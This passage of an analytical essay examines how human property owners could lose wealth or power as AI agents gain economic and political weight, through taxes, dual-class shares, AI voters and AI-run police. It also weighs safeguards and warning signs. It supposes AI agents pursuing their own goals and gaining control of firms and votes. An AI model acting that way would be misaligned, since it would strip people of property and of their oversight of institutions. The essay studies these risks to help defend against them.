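Under an 80 per cent tax, the couple lose their home, but their income triples to 180,000. At 100 per cent, they get nothing for the land and probably nothing for the house, since the buyer would demolish it. Even a 20 per cent tax forces them out. Some places let elderly owners postpone payment until they die or sell, but this would not help the couple for long, because at 5 per cent interest, the debt under the 80 per cent tax would exceed the price of the plot in less than five years.

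The couple can move and live very well if only their neighbourhood has become expensive, but if AI businesses have driven up rents a hundredfold everywhere, 180,000 a year would rent less than a third of a similar plot.

The same tax could also make them rich. If the government divided the revenue equally among households, and the couple's plot was of average value, they would get back what they paid, whatever the rate. The researcher Carl Shulman favours something similar in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* (2024). He argues that once natural resources are the only limit on industry, a government can auction them at the market rate and share the proceeds with almost no harm to production. Someone who could earn $500,000 a year in wages might get $100 million from their share of the resources. In a democracy, he says, the choice "would not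 be a close call". He is less confident about dictatorships and oligarchies.

Shulman's host, Rob Wiblin, asked why people would keep the power to vote for such payments when the state no longer needed them as soldiers or taxpayers. Shulman answered that voters would push hard for the money. They surely would, but his answer assumes that their votes still decide the budget.

### Other lawful ways to ruin an owner

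A tax on energy could be harsher than a tax on land, since people need energy wherever they live. Shulman notes that a human brain runs on about 20 watts and a body on about 100. If an AI system as efficient as a brain did work worth $100 an hour, its owner could afford to pay up to $5,000 for a kilowatt-hour. At that price, the energy to run one human body would cost $500 an hour. Competition between AI systems would drive down the value of their work long before energy became so expensive. But households now pay well under a dollar per kilowatt-hour, so the price could rise a great deal and AI systems could still be profitable to run. A tax on matter would similarly charge a family for every tonne of steel and concrete that it wasn't using profitably.

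Inflation erodes the value of cash and bonds, and combined with an ordinary tax it can also erode the value of shares. If prices rise by 20 per cent in a year and shares earn 5 per cent on top of that, their price rises by 26 per cent. A 25 per cent tax on the gain leaves 19.5 per cent, which is less than inflation, so the owner is slightly poorer. Exempting owners who reinvest all their gains would spare every AI agent that never spends anything, while people who spend some of their gains would still be taxed.

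People can also lose control of their property through company law. Suppose a firm has 100 shares with one vote each, and people own 60 of them. The managers issue 20 new shares with ten votes each and sell them to AI agents at a fair price. People now own half of the company but have only a fifth of the votes. The agents can then stop the dividends, or make the firm buy its supplies from their other businesses at inflated prices. Courts and stock exchanges often restrict such manoeuvres, but owners are protected only as long as those restrictions stay in force.

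Owners may also face rules that only an AI can follow. Kulveit and colleagues expect that the law could become too complex for people to use unaided if AI systems draft and interpret it. If a registry required owners to confirm every title once an hour, an owner would need an AI agent to send 8,760 confirmations a year for each title. An agent that missed one confirmation in 10,000 would have a 58 per cent chance of missing at least one in a year. If the penalty were forfeiture, most owners would lose their titles within a year, even though the rule applied equally to everyone.

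### Democracy as a promise that is hard to break

The opposing case starts from a theory of why elites gave people the vote, published by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in 2006. Goldstein and Salib use it in *Liberalism Forever* to argue that democracy can survive AI. In the model, a rich minority controls taxation and a poor majority can sometimes revolt. The rich would rather share their income than lose everything, but the poor have no reason to believe a promise that the rich can break once the threat of revolt has passed.

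In this example, with invented numbers, an economy produces 100 a year and all of it goes to the rich. The poor have a chance to revolt once every ten years, starting now. They would certainly win, but the fighting would permanently destroy 40 per cent of the economy.

| Choice | The poor receive over 20 years | The rich receive over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| The poor revolt now | 1,200 | 0 |
| The rich hand over everything, but only in years when revolt is possible | 200 | 1,800 |
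| The poor get the vote and set a 65 per cent tax | 1,300 | 700 |

The poor would revolt rather than accept occasional payments, but both sides prefer democracy to revolution. Democracy works because taking the vote away requires either broad consent or a coup, so the majority can keep collecting the tax in the nine years out of ten when it could not revolt.

If AI police made revolt impossible, the rich in this example could keep the whole 2,000. Goldstein and Salib give two reasons this might not happen. First, new technology might also give ordinary citizens powerful weapons, so leaders would have more to fear from them than they do today. Second, if a government relied on AI agents to suppress its citizens, those agents might have goals of their own. Poor agents might want taxes and transfers too, so the leaders would have to bargain with them.

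Neither answer is very reassuring for people who live on investments. In the first, any angry citizen can build a terrible weapon, which threatens property as well as governments. In the second, AI agents take the place of the poor majority, and human owners look much like the rich minority. The model would then imply that people should offer the agents a binding share of the wealth before the agents could take all of it. That might keep the peace, but it would reduce the human share.

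A later paper, *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2017), models a continuing contest between the state and its citizens, in which the most capable states are those that neither side dominates. This implies that, historically, a ruler who crushed civil society ended up with a less capable state. AI might remove that drawback by supplying the capability directly.

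### Replies to the pessimists

Goldstein and Salib also respond directly to *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that voters do not want to starve, so if AI took most jobs, nearly everyone would demand redistribution, instead of only a small, poor minority. People who received large transfers would remain the economy's main customers, so businesses would still produce what they wanted.

They also think the comparison with rentier states is wrong. The economist Hazem Beblawi defined a rentier state as one that relies on income from abroad, which only a few citizens help to collect. A country that taxed AI businesses at home would depend on the citizens who owned them. If the owners refused to pay or shut down production, the government would lose revenue, as it does in a strike.

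This is convincing for someone who owns a factory and can lock the gates. It is much less convincing for a pensioner with an index fund, because companies pay their taxes before shareholders see any money, and a small shareholder cannot shut anything down. Whoever runs the machines can, and if AI agents run them, the state will need the agents' cooperation more than the pensioner's.

Goldstein and Salib add that if a single company owned all the AI, a democratic majority could easily expropriate it or regulate it heavily, and share the benefits. They admit that this would slow growth, and it would also wipe out the company's shareholders. Democracy may protect people's living standards very well while doing little to protect any particular person's property, so someone who owns only AI shares risks losing their wealth to voters as well as to AIs.

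Trammell and Ho offer a simpler reason for hope. Nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose work earns little, including elderly, disabled and destitute people. The system lasts because taxpayers fund the courts that punish tax evasion, and each taxpayer knows that those courts would punish them too if they didn't pay. Support for disabled and destitute people is useful evidence because neither group has much power. But the taxpayers who fund it are human, and they can imagine needing it themselves after an accident or a bad year. No country has yet supported nearly all its people from the output of beings that could never be in the same position.

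Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that everyone would lose power. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the people who own the capital. If the systems did earn wages, cheap copying could push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, or governments could tax them at more than 50 per cent. Only dozens of people lead the main countries and AI companies, so they should be able to agree not to compete to the point of losing control. Davidson guesses that, if AI is aligned, all humans losing power is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power among a few people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

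Davidson's argument suggests that those few dozen people would keep their influence over the law, but everyone else could still lose theirs. A pensioner who cannot pay the land tax is not helped by the fact that a human billionaire set the rate. Davidson accepts that this concentration of power is a real risk, but thinks society can deal with gradual problems as they appear, perhaps with help from AI. That works only if voters notice the problems in time and can still act on them.

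Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects people to act, possibly before the technology arrives. He complains that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and show societies sliding into disaster without a fight. People respond to what they expect, as when depositors who fear a bank failure cause one by withdrawing their money. He therefore predicts that the prospect of advanced AI could itself produce political movements, conflict and sudden changes of direction. He is probably right that resistance will be fierce, but he does not predict who will win. Angry voters who have lost their jobs might tax AI agents, or they might target owners of AI shares.

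All these replies depend to some extent on officials and police doing what voters decide. Mowshowitz doubts that they will once voters no longer provide economic or military power. Shulman has discussed with 80,000 Hours how hard it would be to prevent coups when armies and police depend on AI. The safest time to fix the rules is while people still staff those institutions.

### Four safeguards and how each could fail

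| Safeguard | What it does for an owner | How somebody could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional protection | Stops an ordinary majority from taking property without payment | Amend the constitution, appoint friendly judges, or raise taxes instead |
| Human votes and vetoes | Let people remove officials and block new laws | Create AI voters, mislead the human ones, or use powers that already exist |
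| AI systems trained to obey the law | Make AI police and officials refuse illegal orders | Change the law, or retrain the systems |
| Ownership in several countries | Keeps any one government from taking everything | Act together with other governments, or tax the owner at home |

Amending the American constitution normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and the approval of 38 states. That is difficult, but India managed to amend its own constitution to abolish its princes' pensions. Constitutional rules against seizure also rarely stop a government from imposing an ordinary tax, so they would not have helped the couple with the valuable plot. The couple would have needed a different clause, such as one limiting the tax on a main home to a tenth of the household's income.

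Giving AI systems the vote would require rules to stop anyone from gaining votes by copying them. If an AI voter cost $10 to create, anyone with a little over $2 billion could outvote 200 million people. Goldstein and Salib suggest denying the vote to AI systems that merely do what a human tells them, limiting how fast AI agents can reproduce, or capping their combined vote. They also suggest putting such rules in the constitution. A cap would have to be low. If AI agents had a fifth of all votes and voted together, they would win with just over 37.5 per cent of the human vote.

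A veto protects the status quo better than a vote does, because it works even when humans are a minority. Every change to tax, company or property law could require the approval of a human chamber. But a veto can block only new decisions. The couple's tax bill rose under an old law, and inflation can ruin bondholders without any new law. The chamber would therefore also need the power to suspend existing rules, and its members would need to understand those rules without relying on the systems they were supposed to check.

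Training AI systems to obey the law would restore some of the protection that people get from police officers who refuse illegal orders. *Rapid fire governance*, a proposal for improving American democracy, would require government AI to obey the constitution. Congress could monitor everything the executive's systems wrote, including their reasoning, and suspend payment for their computing power if they broke the rules. It would need to act quickly because such systems could do years of damage in a month. However, an AI that obeyed the law perfectly would also collect the couple's 480,000, so the value of this safeguard depends on who writes the law.

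Spreading assets over several countries doesn't require anyone's permission. But if someone holds shares from ten countries through one broker, a single court order may freeze them all. The owner's home country can also tax foreign income. To be really protected, an owner needs to hold title to some assets through institutions in other countries, and perhaps have the right to live in one of them.

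Kulveit and colleagues would also limit what AI systems may own and tax their revenues progressively. They regard such limits as stopgaps, because the incentive to evade a rule grows with the money it costs, and countries that refuse to adopt it may grow faster. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the whole process. The safeguards are still worth combining, since they fail for different reasons. For example, a foreign registrar may be beyond the control of a government that has captured its own courts, but it cannot stop a tax that a human chamber could have vetoed.

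### Warning signs

Some signs should appear before owners start losing property. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how complex legislation has become. An owner could watch several things that bear more directly on title:

- The share of public revenue that people could withhold. The American government gets about four-fifths of its revenue from income and payroll taxes on individuals. If that fell to a fifth, a refusal by every taxpayer in the country would hurt it no more than a bad recession.
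- Whether human lawyers can follow the courts. Each year, a bar association could give experienced lawyers 100 randomly chosen property judgments and ask them to explain the reasoning without AI help. A fall from 90 successes to 60 would be alarming even if every judgment was correct.
- How often a person can still say no. This includes judges who overrule an AI's draft, officers who decline to carry out an eviction, and legislators who reject a bill that their AI advisers recommend. If the number falls to zero, the advice may have become excellent, or the people may have stopped checking it.
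- Taxes and fees on homes as a fraction of their owners' incomes. A rising average is a warning, but forced sales in a few districts near power stations would probably come first.
- New shares with extra votes, and new exemptions that AI businesses can use but households cannot.

Some of these signs would leave less time to respond than others. A government could repeal a bad exemption within a year, but training a new generation of judges and police officers after the last ones had retired would take much longer. A country that wants to keep the option of human courts therefore has to go on hiring people for them, even while AI does the job better and more cheaply.
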